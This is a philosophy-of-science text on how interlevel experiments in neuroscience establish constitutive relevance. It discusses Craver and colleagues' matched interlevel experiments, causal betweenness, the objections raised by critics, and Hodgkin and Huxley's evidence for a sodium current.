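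But the dispute is only partly about description. The total current across the membrane is the sum of the separate currents at the same instant, so a change in one changes the total with no delay. This relation is synchronic in the original sense, so it is a counterexample to the view that *all* constitutive relations in biology are diachronic.

The voltage at any moment, by contrast, depends on the current that has flowed up to then. To explain the action potential, a neuroscientist needs both the sum of the currents at each moment and the causal relations between one moment and the next. Kistler similarly holds that models of mechanisms should represent both constitutive and causal relations.

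## 2021: Matched experiments and causal betweenness

By 2021 Craver accepted that nobody can perform an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to one of its own parts. He and his colleagues replaced MM with *matched interlevel experiments* (MIE), a test that doesn't require such an intervention. Like Harinen and Prychitko before them, they check whether a part's activity lies between a process's input and its output. They also identify constitutive relevance with this position, which they call *causal betweenness*.

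### Starting a process instead of changing a whole

The usual diagram of a mechanism, which Craver used in 2007, puts a large oval for ψ above several smaller ones for the φs. To show an experiment, he drew one arrow where the experimenter intervenes and another where she measures. One arrow touched the upper oval and the other a lower one, which suggests that a cause must run between the two ovals.

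Craver and colleagues replace this diagram with a row of events:

ψin → φ₁ → φ₂ → … → ψout

In the worm, the φs between the touch and the backward movement include ALML firing and muscles contracting. ψ is the whole transition from ψin to ψout, not another event in the sequence. Craver and colleagues say that this transition is identical to the organised activities in between.

An experimenter who taps the worm's head to see whether ALML fires is therefore intervening on ψin, not on ψ. The tap and the firing are distinct events, so one can cause the other without breaking Lewis's principle. Supervenience is no obstacle either, because the touch does not supervene on the firing that follows it. Baumgartner and Gebharter had considered three ways to connect a top-down intervention I with a whole and its part, all of which failed. Craver and colleagues add a fourth:

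I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

Craver had already written in 2007 that interlevel experiments aim to show that a part's activity lies causally between a mechanism's inputs and outputs, but he did not include this in the conditions of MM.

The row of events is a simplification. Craver and colleagues compare a real process, which can branch, rejoin and contain spare routes, to a rope of entwined fibres. The same part can also appear at several stages, as the heart does in blood circulation.

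MIE also drops MM's requirement that X be a part of S. If S is only a name for everything that takes part in ψ, then each of those things is trivially a part of S. Dropping the requirement removes Leuridan's problem about the bacteria inside an aphid. If the bacteria help turn plant sap into growth, they can be components of that process whether or not they are parts of the aphid. Similarly, in a conversation, one person's reply comes between two of the other person's remarks, which makes it a component of the conversation but not of the other person.

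The mechanism's boundary now depends on how we choose ψin and ψout. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, which applies the new test to the extended mind, identifies a phenomenon by its typical inputs and outputs.

### The four conditions

According to MIE, four conditions together are enough to establish that φ is constitutively relevant to ψ:

- CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter starts ψin but prevents or reduces φ, ψout changes or fails to occur.
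- CR1e (excitation): when she stimulates φ directly, ψout occurs.
- CR2* (activation): when she starts ψin and ψout occurs, φ occurs too.
- Matching: the φ that she inhibits or stimulates is the same kind of activity as the φ that ψin produces, and the two have overlapping ranges of values.

Suppose that each variable can only be on or off. The experiments should then give these results, where "set" marks what the experimenter controls directly:

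| Experiment | ψin | φ | ψout |
|---|---|---|---|
| control | off | off | off |
| CR1i | on (set) | off (set) | off |
| CR1e | off | on (set) | on |
| CR2* | on (set) | on | on |

CR2* shows that the touch turns φ on, provided that φ is off in the control. Scientists often call such experiments merely correlational, because they record what a part does while the whole behaves. Craver and colleagues say this is only half true, since the experimenter causes the touch and can see what follows from it. But the result doesn't show that φ has any further effect. The neuron PVM would pass this test, because it responds to a touch on the rear of the body as the worm escapes.

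In the CR1i experiment, the touch is on, as in CR2*, but φ is off and the worm doesn't move. The worm's response to the touch therefore depends on φ. This dependence still doesn't distinguish a neuron that carries the signal from something the worm merely needs to move at all, such as oxygen.

CR1e helps with that distinction because it requires φ to bring about the reversal when nobody has touched the worm, which extra oxygen would not do. But CR1e alone doesn't show that a touch ever acts through φ.

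The combination also helps with the nervous person completing words, whose heartbeat seemed to pass MM. Making her heart beat faster would not make her say "motor", so her heartbeat fails CR1e, and MIE gives no reason to count it as a component. MIE doesn't rule it out either, because it gives only sufficient conditions for relevance.

The on/off version of the test is very strict. In the table, ψout has the same value as φ whatever the value of ψin. If two neurons had to fire together to make the worm reverse, stimulating either one alone would not make it reverse, so each would fail CR1e. If either neuron were enough by itself, the worm would still reverse when one was silenced, so each would fail CR1i. The on/off version can therefore identify parts in a single causal chain, but not parts that work in parallel.

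The general wording is less strict, since any change in ψout satisfies CR1i. Craver and colleagues also point to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on *causal mediation*, in which one variable affects another partly or wholly through a third. Pearl's methods apply to quantities that vary by degree, such as a firing rate.

The published experiments on the worm fall just short of meeting MIE for ALML. Shipley and colleagues stimulated ALML and its partner together. Cho and colleagues' worms could hardly move, so ψout was missing from the recording experiment. Removing MEC-4 affects the other touch neurons as well as ALML.

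This would lead few biologists to doubt that ALML belongs to the mechanism, so they evidently also rely on other evidence, such as the wiring diagram. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks whether MIE is meant to describe what scientists do or only to list conditions that would be jointly sufficient. It is more plausible as a list of conditions.

### Why the activities must match

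Craver and colleagues added the matching condition because an experimenter can use one word for two different activities. Suppose touching a worm's head with a hair makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts. An experimenter then stimulates the neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. She might report that the neuron was "activated" both times. But the touch caused the bursts and the steady train caused the turn, so she has not shown that the bursts can make the worm turn, or that a touch ever produces a steady train.

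The activities can also be of the same kind but differ in amount. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. So does extreme stimulation, which can also poison and kill the neuron. Brushing never drives the firing rate high enough to kill ALML, but if we ignored the amounts, we might wrongly conclude that ALML's firing lies between the brushing and the neuron's death.

This second example shows why two causal links do not always make a chain, but it doesn't show that MIE needs a separate matching condition, because the other conditions already exclude the case. If ψin is the brushing and ψout is the neuron's death, the brushing never produces ψout, so an experimenter would have no death to record in the CR2* experiment and none to prevent in the CR1i experiment.

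Matching is needed when ψin does produce ψout, but by another route. Suppose that ALML fires 5 times per second at rest and 40 times after a touch, but that a different neuron is what makes the worm reverse. Suppose also that the interneurons stop working if they receive no input from ALML at all, and that they start a reversal by themselves if ALML fires more than 100 times per second. Three experiments would then give these results:

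- If the experimenter silences ALML and touches the worm, it does not reverse.
- If she drives ALML at 150 spikes per second, the worm reverses without a touch.
- If she touches an intact worm, ALML fires 40 times per second and the worm reverses.

CR1i, CR1e and CR2* all hold, but the rise from 5 to 40 contributes nothing to the reversal. Only the matching requirement fails, because a rate of 150 is far above any that a touch produces, and this failure is all that keeps us from counting the rise as a component.

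Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say in general what makes two activities the same kind, or how much their values must overlap. An inhibition is probably easier to match than a stimulation. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, a paper on the neural basis of consciousness, gives the example of rats navigating familiar mazes, where some experimenters recorded from the hippocampus and others inhibited it. Inhibiting a region stops whatever pattern of activity would have occurred there, so the experimenter doesn't have to imitate the pattern. But it also stops everything else the region was doing, so it is weaker evidence that this particular pattern mattered.

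### Reichenbach's definition of "between"

MIE is a claim about evidence. Craver and colleagues claim that this evidence shows that φ is constitutively relevant to ψ because φ lies causally between ψin and ψout. Betweenness here is a three-place relation among particular events, such as one touch, one firing of ALML and one movement backwards.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had tried to define this relation by probabilities in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Write P(C|B) for the probability of C given B. On Reichenbach's definition, B is causally between A and C if:

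- 1 > P(C|B) > P(C|A) > P(C) > 0
- 1 > P(A|B) > P(A|C) > P(A) > 0
- P(C|A and B) = P(C|B)

The first line means that A makes C more likely and that B makes it more likely still. The second line is the same condition with A and C swapped. The third means that once we know B has happened, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of C. In such cases, Reichenbach said that B *screens off* A from C.

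Suppose someone touches a worm on half of occasions. ALML fires on 80 per cent of occasions with a touch and 10 per cent without. The worm reverses on 90 per cent of occasions when ALML fires and 10 per cent when it doesn't, whether or not there was a touch. If A is the touch, B the firing and C the reversal, then P(C|B) is 0.9, P(C|A) is 0.74 and P(C) is 0.46. In the other direction, P(A|B) is about 0.89, P(A|C) about 0.80 and P(A) 0.5. All three lines hold, so the firing is between the touch and the reversal.

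Chvátal and Wu (2009), in *On Reichenbach's causal betweenness*, point out that Reichenbach's conditions stay the same if we swap A and C, and that B need not happen between them in time. Reichenbach wanted to explain time order by causal order, so he could not assume that causes come before their effects. As a result, a common cause can satisfy his definition. If a barometer is slightly unreliable and some storms arrive without a fall in air pressure, the fall in pressure counts as "between" the movement of the needle and the storm. A component that contributes to a process must therefore be between the process's input and output in a stronger sense.

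The definition also fails for perfectly reliable mechanisms. If a touch always made the worm reverse, P(C|A) would be 1, and no event in between could make the reversal more likely. The simple on/off worm passes every experiment in MIE, but under this definition nothing would count as between its input and its output.

### Causes that make their effects less likely

Craver and colleagues reject Reichenbach's definition for a different reason, which comes from Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* (1980). Salmon argued that an event can lead to an outcome while making it less likely. In an example he takes from Deborah Rosen, a good golfer's ball hits a branch, which makes the ball less likely to go in the hole, but it bounces off the branch and goes in.

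In the dice game craps, a player starts with slightly less than an even chance of winning. If her first throw is a 4, her chance falls to one in three, because she now has to throw another 4 before a 7. But if she does, the first 4 was a step on the way to her win.

One reply, which Rosen gives, is to describe the intermediate event in more detail. Given the exact angle and speed at which the ball struck the branch, perhaps it was likely to go in. Another, from the statistician I. J. Good, is to add more events to the chain until each one makes the next more likely. Salmon doubts that these replies always work, and he invents an atom to show why. The atom starts at energy level 4. It drops to level 3 with probability 3/4 or to level 2 with probability 1/4. From level 3 it drops to level 1 with probability 3/4, and from level 2 with probability 1/4. The probability that it reaches level 1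 is therefore

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16.

If the atom drops to level 2, the probability that it reaches level 1 falls to 1/4. But when it goes from 4 to 2 to 1, level 2 is plainly an intermediate stage. No further facts about the atom would make the second drop more likely, and nobody can follow it between levels to find additional steps.

The same thing could happen in a worm. Suppose a touch usually excites a neuron with strong connections to the motor system, but sometimes excites only a weakly connected one. If we learned that only the weakly connected neuron had fired, we would think the worm less likely to reverse than if we knew only about the touch. But if the worm did reverse, that neuron would have been part of how the touch caused the reversal.

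Salmon concluded that we cannot define causal relations by the probabilities of separate events alone. We also need the continuous physical process that connects the events, such as the flight of the golf ball from the tee to the branch and from the branch to the hole. Craver and colleagues adopt this view. For them, φ lies between ψin and ψout only if ψin contributes to producing φ through one process and φ contributes to producing ψout through another.

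This definition excludes the common cause, because no process runs from the needle to the air pressure. It also explains why MIE's experiments are informative. If touching the worm changes ALML's firing, and changing the firing changes the movement, a process probably connects them. Craver and colleagues insist that such results are evidence of a productive process, not what it consists in.

But when a mechanism works by inhibition, an experiment can show that a component makes a difference without showing what process connects it to the effect. Suppose that a neuron normally prevents a muscle from contracting and that a touch silences this neuron, so the muscle contracts. An experimenter could detect the difference the silence makes, but it is hard to see what a silent neuron transmits to the muscle. Many accounts of production describe basic physical processes, such as a moving ball, and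 have trouble with cases like this. Until someone provides a better account, the relation that is supposed to explain MIE's results will be harder to understand than the results themselves. Craver and colleagues hope that such an account will allow for inhibition, and for processes that connect large-scale events such as a brush on the head and a turn of the body.

Critics have also asked whether constitution remains distinctive under the new account. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) argues that the account reduces constitution to causal mediation.

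### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues call MIE sufficient but not necessary for two reasons. First, scientists have other evidence about what lies between an input and an output. They can observe which events happen first, or use correlations to narrow down the possible mechanisms. Anatomy can also help, since two neurons that share no synapse probably don't signal to each other directly. Second, MIE cannot detect some components at all.

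For example, a person's two kidneys both fail CR1i, because either can make up for the loss of the other unless the body is under unusual strain. But normally both work, and when they do, both lie between input and output.

Baumgartner and Casini point out that scientists can already deal with this by holding the right kidney's contribution fixed and then testing whether the left one makes a difference. The kidney case is therefore a problem for CR1i, under which an experimenter changes one part and lets the others respond, but not for experiments in general.

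*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a motor area on each side of its brain predicts the movement. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced the area on one side, which disturbed this activity, but it recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. An experimenter who silenced only one side would have seen that the brain can recover, but not that the recovery fails when both sides are disturbed.

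The bottom bracket of a bicycle is harder for the account to handle. It holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Let ψin be the push on the pedals and ψout the bicycle's forward motion. The spindle passes all the tests, because pushing the pedals turns it, and directly turning it moves the bicycle. The bracket passes only the inhibition test. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nothing we do to the bracket will drive the bicycle along a flat road.

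Craver and colleagues call the bracket a *standing condition*, something that the process needs but that its input does not change. They think every mechanism has them. In the worm, a touch does not create the neuron ALML or alter the structure of a transmitter molecule, but the reversal depends on both. ALML's existence is therefore a standing condition, while its firing is an activity that the touch causes.

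They still want to count the bracket as a component, because it is clearly part of the drive train. But pedalling does not help to produce the bracket, so by their own definition the bracket doesn't seem to lie between the pedalling and the motion. They answer that betweenness holds among events. Pedalling causes the spindle to turn in the bracket, and this event moves the bicycle. The bracket lies between the pedalling and the motion in the sense that it takes part in this event.

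This makes it difficult to say what else takes part. The spindle also turns in the air and in the Earth's gravity, and we don't ordinarily count either as a component of the bicycle. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that passive structures may lie between an input and an output in a different way from active ones, but they do not explain the difference. Partly because of the bracket example, Baumgartner and Casini find three readings of "causally between" in the paper.

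### From one reversal to reversals in general

If betweenness relates particular events, no experiment can test all of MIE's conditions on the same events. An experimenter can't both silence ALML and let it fire during the same touch. She has to compare different touches, and often different worms, so her results support a general claim about what ALML does in worms of this kind. But betweenness, which is supposed to make that claim true, holds only within individual reversals.

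If a touch acts through ALML in some reversals and only through AVM in others, ALML's firing is between input and output only in the first group, and it isn't obvious whether ALML is a component of the mechanism for reversing in general. Craver and colleagues leave the extension from single events to types of event for later work, but suggest starting from Couch's and Harbecke's regularity accounts. These would allow ALML and AVM to belong to different sufficient sets, as the two kidneys do. Craver and colleagues have not worked out how to combine such sets with a productive process that runs through each reversal.

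## 2019 to 2025: What "causally between" could mean

The view that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness depends heavily on what "between" means. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) find three readings in the work of Craver and colleagues and argue that none fits MIE. Any reading also faces an older objection, that finding what lies between an input and an output is ordinary causal discovery, so nothing distinctively constitutive is left.

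### A chain by another name

In *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (2017, printed in 2019), Weinberger objects to how Harinen assigns levels. Harinen describes ψin and ψout as higher-level and φ as lower-level, but φ is not a part of either, so Weinberger sees no reason to put them at different levels. A touch causes ALML to fire in the same sense in which ALML's firing causes activity in the next neuron. If we renamed ψin, φ and ψout as X, Y and Z, the explanation would lose nothing.

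A defender could answer that φ is still part of the whole process ψ. Weinberger replies that "part-whole relationships are cheap". If X causes Y and Y causes Z, we can call the whole chain C. Y is then part of C, and neither causes the other, but naming the chain explains nothing beyond what the two causal links already explained.

He does think scientists have good reason to study what lies between an input and an output, because it helps them predict when the input will still produce the output. In his example, a drug lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure. Scientists suspect the drug works better in people with high blood pressure, and they wonder whether to add a second drug that stops the rise. Suppose average cholesterol is 240 without the first drug and 200 with it, but would be 220 if patients took the drug and kept the blood pressure they would have had without it. The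 second drug would then halve the benefit. Judea Pearl's methods for causal mediation define such quantities precisely, without reference to levels or components.

Craver and colleagues welcome the connection with Pearl's work and say that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation. They give up one of Craver's 2007 aims, which was to describe a relation of relevance other than causation. Baumgartner and Casini point out that no experiment in MIE changes the phenomenon, if the phenomenon is the relation between touch and movement. Tapping the worm changes only the input. To change the relation, an experimenter would have to do something like rewire the worm's nervous system.

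The objection shows that the betweenness view makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, not that the view is false. Many biologists could accept this consequence. But parts can also explain wholes in other ways. For example, an object's weight depends non-causally on the weights of its parts. Weinberger sets such cases aside because they don't show how parts work together to produce a behaviour. The total current across a neuron's membrane is harder to set aside because, although it is also a simple sum, neuroscientists need it to explain an action potential.

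### On a path

The simplest reading of "between" is that φ lies on a directed path from ψin to ψout:

ψin → φ → ψout

An arrow from one variable to another means that, in some circumstances, some change in the first would change the second if the other variables stayed fixed. Craver and colleagues use arrows this way in their diagrams, and Harinen, whom they follow, seems to have had paths in mind.

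On this reading, MIE requires more experiments than necessary. The activation experiment (CR2*) shows that the touch changes φ, which establishes the first arrow. It can't establish the second, because the touch might cause φ and the reversal separately. Either stimulating φ (CR1e) or inhibiting φ during a touch (CR1i) can show that φ affects the reversal. CR2* and either one of these therefore establish the path, and Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the remaining experiment is redundant.

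In practice, however, the two are not interchangeable. Suppose that blood pressure in Weinberger's example affects cholesterol only in people who take the drug. Preventing the rise in blood pressure would then reveal its contribution, but raising blood pressure without the drug would not. A scientist may therefore need to try both experiments to find a path, but only one has to succeed, whereas MIE requires both to succeed.

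The path reading also doesn't require matching. Some change in ψin must change φ, and some change in φ must change ψout, but these don't have to be the same change in φ. In the imaginary worm described earlier, a touch makes ALML fire 40 times per second, but only a rate above 100 can start a reversal. Both arrows exist, so ALML's firing is on a path, and the path reading makes it a constituent even though the rise to 40 contributes nothing. Craver and colleagues added the matching condition to exclude cases like this, so they probably mean something stronger by "causally between".

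### Influence that gets all the way through

They do say something stronger when they require one productive process from ψin to φ and another from φ to ψout. Baumgartner and Casini interpret this as a claim about particular values of the variables. The value of φ that ψin brings about must itself make a difference to ψout.

They illustrate the difference between a path and a process with an example from the computer scientist Richard Neapolitan. Suppose that a man's testosterone is at 100 units, that finasteride can lower it to 70 at most, and that hair grows only when it is below 50. There is a path from the drug through testosterone to hair growth, but no dose makes any hair grow, because the drug can't lower testosterone enough. (The example simplifies the pharmacology. Finasteride mainly lowers a related hormone, and doctors do prescribe it for hair loss.)

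The path from the drug to the hair would have to contain an *active route*, a term from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A path is an active route if a change in the input can travel along it to the output under some single set of background conditions. To make hair grow, an experimenter would have to lower testosterone below 50, but the drug never produces a value that low. The intervention and the observation therefore don't match, which is why MIE doesn't count testosterone as a constituent.

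### Three experiments in three backgrounds

Baumgartner and Casini then construct a case in which the values do match and MIE still gives the wrong answer. They describe it abstractly, but a worm can illustrate it. ψin is a touch, ψout is a reversal, and φ is the firing of one neuron. Ω is the firing of a second neuron, on another path from touch to reversal. Each of these is either on or off. Δ stands for the background conditions, perhaps the worm's temperature or how recently it has eaten. Δ can be δ₁, δ₂ or δ₃, and the touch does not affect it.

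Three equations govern the worm. In them, ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the name of a variable by itself means that it is on:

1. Ω ↔ ψin
2. φ ↔ δ₁ ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ψin)
3. ψout ↔ (δ₁ ∧ Ω ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₂ ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₃ ∧ Ω)

By the first equation, the second neuron fires whenever someone touches the worm. The other two come to this:

| Background | When is φ on? | When does the worm reverse? |
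|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | always | when Ω and φ are both on |
| δ₂ | never, unless someone stimulates it | when φ is on |
| δ₃ | when someone touches the worm | when Ω is on |

Suppose an experimenter happens to inhibit φ when the background is δ₁. She touches the worm, turning on Ω. φ is already on, so the worm reverses. She then silences φ, and the reversal stops, as CR1i requires.

She runs the excitation experiment in δ₂, where nobody touches the worm and φ is off. When she stimulates φ, the worm reverses, as CR1e requires.

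By the time of the activation experiment, the background is δ₃. She touches the worm, both neurons fire and the worm reverses, as CR2* requires. The reversal comes about through Ω alone, but nothing in the experiment reveals this. Here are the three results together:

| Experiment | Δ | ψin | Ω | φ | ψout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR1i | δ₁ | on (set) | on | off (set) | off |
| CR1e | δ₂ | off | off | on (set) | on |
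| CR2* | δ₃ | on (set) | on | on | on |

The values of φ also match, because she produced the same firing in δ₂ that she detected in δ₃. All of MIE's conditions hold, so φ should be constitutively relevant to the reversal.

But a touch never affects the reversal through φ. In δ₁ and δ₂, φ can affect the reversal, but a touch makes no difference to φ. In δ₃, a touch turns φ on, but φ makes no difference to the reversal. Because the two halves of the path never work in the same background, the path is never an active route and no process runs along it. Craver and colleagues claim only that MIE is sufficient for constitutive relevance, and that claim is false if betweenness requires such a process.

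Scientists already have a test that gives the right answer in this case. Once they know which paths connect ψin to ψout, they block all but one, keep the background fixed and see whether changing ψin still changes ψout. To test φ, our experimenter holds Ω fixed. If she keeps Ω off, the worm never reverses, with or without a touch, in any of the three backgrounds. If she keeps Ω on, the worm always reverses in δ₁ and δ₃ and never in δ₂, whether or not it is touched. So no active route runs through φ. If she keeps φ off and lets Ω respond, a touch makes the worm reverse in δ₃, so the route through Ω is active and only Ω is a constituent.

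### Keeping the background fixed

The obvious reply is that nobody should combine results from three different backgrounds. MM applied only "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", and Craver and colleagues could attach the same restriction to MIE. Baumgartner and Casini's worm would then have to pass all three experiments in one background, which it can't. In δ₁, stimulating φ without a touch does nothing, because Ω is off. In δ₂, a touch doesn't make the worm reverse at all. In δ₃, neither silencing nor stimulating φ affects the reversal.

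This reply blocks the counterexample and also explains why the excitation experiment is informative. Weinberger asks how we could find out whether closing a refrigerator door turns off the light because the door presses a button. We can leave the door open and press the button by hand. This is informative because a finger puts the button in the same state as the door would. The excitation experiment works the same way if the background stays fixed. The experimenter turns φ on, as a touch would, but without touching the worm, so every other path stays as it was. If the worm reverses, then a change that a touch would produce in φ is enough to produce the reversal, and the route through φ is active.

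The experimenter doesn't need to know what the other paths are, or even whether there are any. This is an advantage over the standard test, in which she has to know about Ω to hold it fixed. Baumgartner and Casini admit that the standard test takes a lot of background knowledge.

For the reply to work in general, Craver and colleagues would also have to tighten the matching condition, which requires only that the values of φ fall within overlapping ranges. Suppose that touches make a neuron fire 30 to 60 times per second, and that an experimenter drives it at rates from 50 to 150. The ranges overlap, but if only rates above 100 start a reversal, she has learned nothing about what a touch does. She has to set φ to a value that a touch produces.

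With both amendments, MIE seems sufficient for an active route. The complaint about redundancy still applies, since one successful excitation or inhibition would be enough alongside the activation experiment, but redundancy doesn't make the condition insufficient.

The first amendment is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because neuroscientists usually assemble their evidence from different laboratories and different animals. Cho and colleagues recorded from ALM in worms that a narrow channel kept almost still, while Shipley and colleagues stimulated it in worms that were crawling freely. Whether a worm can move might well affect how its neurons respond to touch or how they influence its muscles. So even without a creature as contrived as Baumgartner and Casini's, there is reason to worry that two halves of a path were never active together.

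### The bracket and gravity

The path and process readings both exclude the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which Craver and colleagues insist is a constituent. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so no path runs from the pedalling through the bracket to the motion. Baumgartner and Casini therefore consider a third reading, on which φ is between ψin and ψout if it is on an active route or if it *modulates* one. A modulator affects how much difference the input makes to the output. For example, oxygen modulates the effect of a burning match on a forest, because the match doesn't produce the oxygen but starts a fire only if there is some.

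This reading would also change the verdict on the worm with three backgrounds. In δ₁, φ is on whether or not anyone touches the worm, and the worm can't reverse without it. So φ is a standing condition for the route through Ω, much as the bracket is for the bicycle. If standing conditions can be constituents, including φ, as MIE does, may be correct, though not for the reason Craver and colleagues give.

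Scientists can detect modulators with existing methods, because two independent causes of one effect become statistically dependent once we know whether the effect has occurred. Suppose that someone is pedalling half the time, that the bracket is sound 90 per cent of the time, and that the bicycle moves only when both are true. If we know only that the bicycle isn't moving, the probability that someone is pedalling is about 9 per cent. If we also learn that the bracket is broken, that probability returns to 50 per cent. So this reading, like the other two, gives no reason to invent new experiments.

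The word "between" is also a problem. Something that ψin doesn't affect can't be *causally* between ψin and anything else. Craver and colleagues answered that the bracket takes part in the turning of the spindle, but Baumgartner and Casini reply that the friction of the tyres and the weight of the frame take part in such events too. This puts them between the pedalling and the motion in time, and perhaps in space, but the pedalling doesn't cause them. We could say instead that the bracket belongs to the structure that *realises* the process, as a brain might realise a thought, but that relation isn't causal, so it can't support the claim that constitution is causal betweenness.

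Craver and colleagues could weaken their claim to say that a constituent is either causally between ψin and ψout or a standing condition of the process that connects them. But if all standing conditions count, then gravity, a moderate temperature and the forces that hold atoms together are constituents of cycling and of nearly every other process on Earth. The natural way to exclude gravity but keep the bracket is to require that a standing condition be part of the thing that acts, in this case the bicycle. This rule relies on the acting whole S, which MIE removed, and Craver and colleagues regarded its removal as an improvement.

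Bringing back S may cause fewer problems than Baumgartner and Casini suggest. A rule that uses S only to choose among standing conditions doesn't require the impossible interventions that made MM incoherent. Craver and colleagues also claimed only that some processes lack an S. The rule would still bring back older problems, such as whether the bacteria inside an aphid are part of it. It also wouldn't help with the scattering of light in the sky, where nothing plays the role of the bicycle.

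It seems better for the betweenness view to deny that the bracket is a constituent of cycling. It could then say that the spindle's turning is a constituent and that the bracket is a standing condition, which the process needs but does not include. Craver treated the heartbeat in word-stem completion this way in 2007. This wouldn't put the view at a disadvantage to NDC, because Baumgartner and Casini say that the bracket isn't a constituent under NDC either. Any explanation of how a bicycle works should still mention the bracket, but an explanation can mention what a process requires without counting it as a stage of the process.

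### Ruling things out

Baumgartner and Casini also object that MIE is only a sufficient condition, so it can't be used to show that a scientist was wrong to include something in her explanation. This objection doesn't depend on how we read "between". The result that led Craver to exclude blood flow from the mechanism for a mental task now shows only that blood flow fails CR1i, and it doesn't follow that blood flow isn't part of the mechanism.

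This is correct about MIE, but it doesn't carry over to the view that constitution *is* betweenness. On that view, if betweenness requires an active route, whether the change in blood flow is a constituent depends only on whether such a route runs through it. MIE is one way to find out, and scientists can use others. According to Baumgartner and Casini, the standard test for active routes is both sufficient and necessary under ideal conditions, so failing it can show that a part is not a constituent. In practice, such a verdict would be provisional, because nobody can try every background, but verdicts under NDC are provisional too.

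The complaint matters most in the debate about extended cognition, where several philosophers have adopted MIE. Smart (2022) argues that under MIE, a wearable holographic device and the holograms it displays are constituents of the process by which a person predicts a protein's structure. Gillett and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, urge both supporters and opponents of extended cognition to apply the revised test to more cases. Baumgartner and Casini reply that MIE can only favor the supporters, because no experimental result could make it imply that something outside the body is *not* a constituent.

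They are right that MIE can't settle the debate in the opponents' favor, but it may not help the supporters much either. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps useful information in a notebook. Suppose someone asks him where a museum is (ψin), and he looks it up (φ) and gives the address (ψout). Without the notebook he can't answer, so CR1i holds. But if someone opened the notebook in front of him without asking anything, he presumably wouldn't announce the address, so CR1e fails and MIE is inconclusive.

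The test for active routes places Otto's use of the notebook between the question and the answer, because the question leads him to read the page and reading it leads him to the answer. Most opponents of extended cognition would accept these causal claims. But they hold that the notebook affects Otto's thinking without being part of it, and on the betweenness view we can't make that distinction once we have chosen the question and the answer as the start and end of the process.

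An opponent can still dispute where ψ starts and ends. If Otto's thinking starts when he has read the address and ends when he decides what to say, the notebook comes before ψin and is only a cause. If ψ runs from his wish to see an exhibition to his arrival at the museum, the bus he takes is a constituent too, and few people would call the bus part of his mind. No experiment on what lies between two events can show that those events mark the beginning and end of *thinking*.

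## 2020 to 2026: Whether experiments show constitution directly

If experimenters show that an active route from touch to movement runs through ALML's firing, philosophers can accept this result and still disagree about whether it shows that the firing is a constituent of the reversal.

An experiment gives *direct* evidence for a claim if it tests the very relation that the claim is about. It gives *indirect* evidence if we need a further step to reach the claim, usually because the claim would explain the result. Seeing a mouse in the kitchen is direct evidence of mice, while finding droppings is indirect evidence. There are four main views about what interlevel experiments show:

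- Craver, Glennan and Povich identify constitution with causal betweenness, so experiments that reveal betweenness reveal constitution directly.
- Şerban holds that these experiments establish causal mediation and nothing further.
- Baumgartner and Casini hold that experiments support constitution only indirectly, as the best explanation of why nobody can change a phenomenon without changing its parts.
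- Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, treats interlevel experiments as one source of evidence among several. In his view, a claim about what a process consists of gains support by explaining experimental results.

Aizawa calls his account abductive, as do Baumgartner and Casini, but they don't mean quite the same thing. In *A Material Theory of Abduction*, Aizawa says scientists assume that a hypothesis gains *some* support whenever it explains a result. Explaining a result is a weaker requirement than being the best explanation of it, and in *The scientific interpretation of experimental results*, Aizawa (2025) distinguishes his theory from prominent versions of inference to the best explanation.

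### How Hodgkin and Huxley inferred a flow of sodium

Scientists sometimes identify a component that they cannot yet detect. Aizawa and Headley (2022), in *Abduction and Composition*, take their main example from the experiments behind Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential. Hodgkin and Huxley used a *voltage clamp* to hold the voltage across an axon's membrane at a chosen value while they measured the current. They could measure the total current but could not tell which ions carried it. They hypothesized that sodium ions carried the brief initial inward current, which in an unclamped axon produces the rising phase of the action potential.

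In one experiment they depolarised the axon by 65 millivolts, making its inside less negative. In ordinary sea water, a brief inward current appeared, followed by a lasting outward one. In sea water with choline in place of sodium, the inward current disappeared. It came back when they returned the axon to ordinary sea water, so the choline had not destroyed the membrane's ability to produce it.

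They then varied the strength of the depolarisation. Sodium is much more concentrated outside the axon than inside. This difference drives sodium inwards, but a positive voltage inside the axon drives it outwards. If sodium carries the early current, a strong enough depolarisation should reverse that current, and it did. In the choline solution, where the only sodium was inside the axon, the early current flowed outwards at all but the weakest depolarisation.

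The most precise test concerned the voltage at which the early current reverses. For sodium, this should be the voltage at which the two influences balance. If an experimenter lowers the sodium concentration outside from c to c′, the balance point should move by:

shift = (RT/F) ln(c/c′)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the Faraday constant, which is the charge on one mole of singly charged ions. The concentration inside the axon cancels out, so the prediction does not depend on it. Hodgkin and Huxley obtained these results:

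| Axon | Temperature | Outside sodium, compared with normal | Predicted shift | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 °C | 30% | 28.9 mV | 30 mV |
| 20 | 6.3 °C | 10% | 55.3 mV | 55 mV |
| 21 | 8.5 °C | 10% | 55.6 mV | 56 mV |
| 21 | 8.5 °C | 10% | 55.6 mV | 54 mV |

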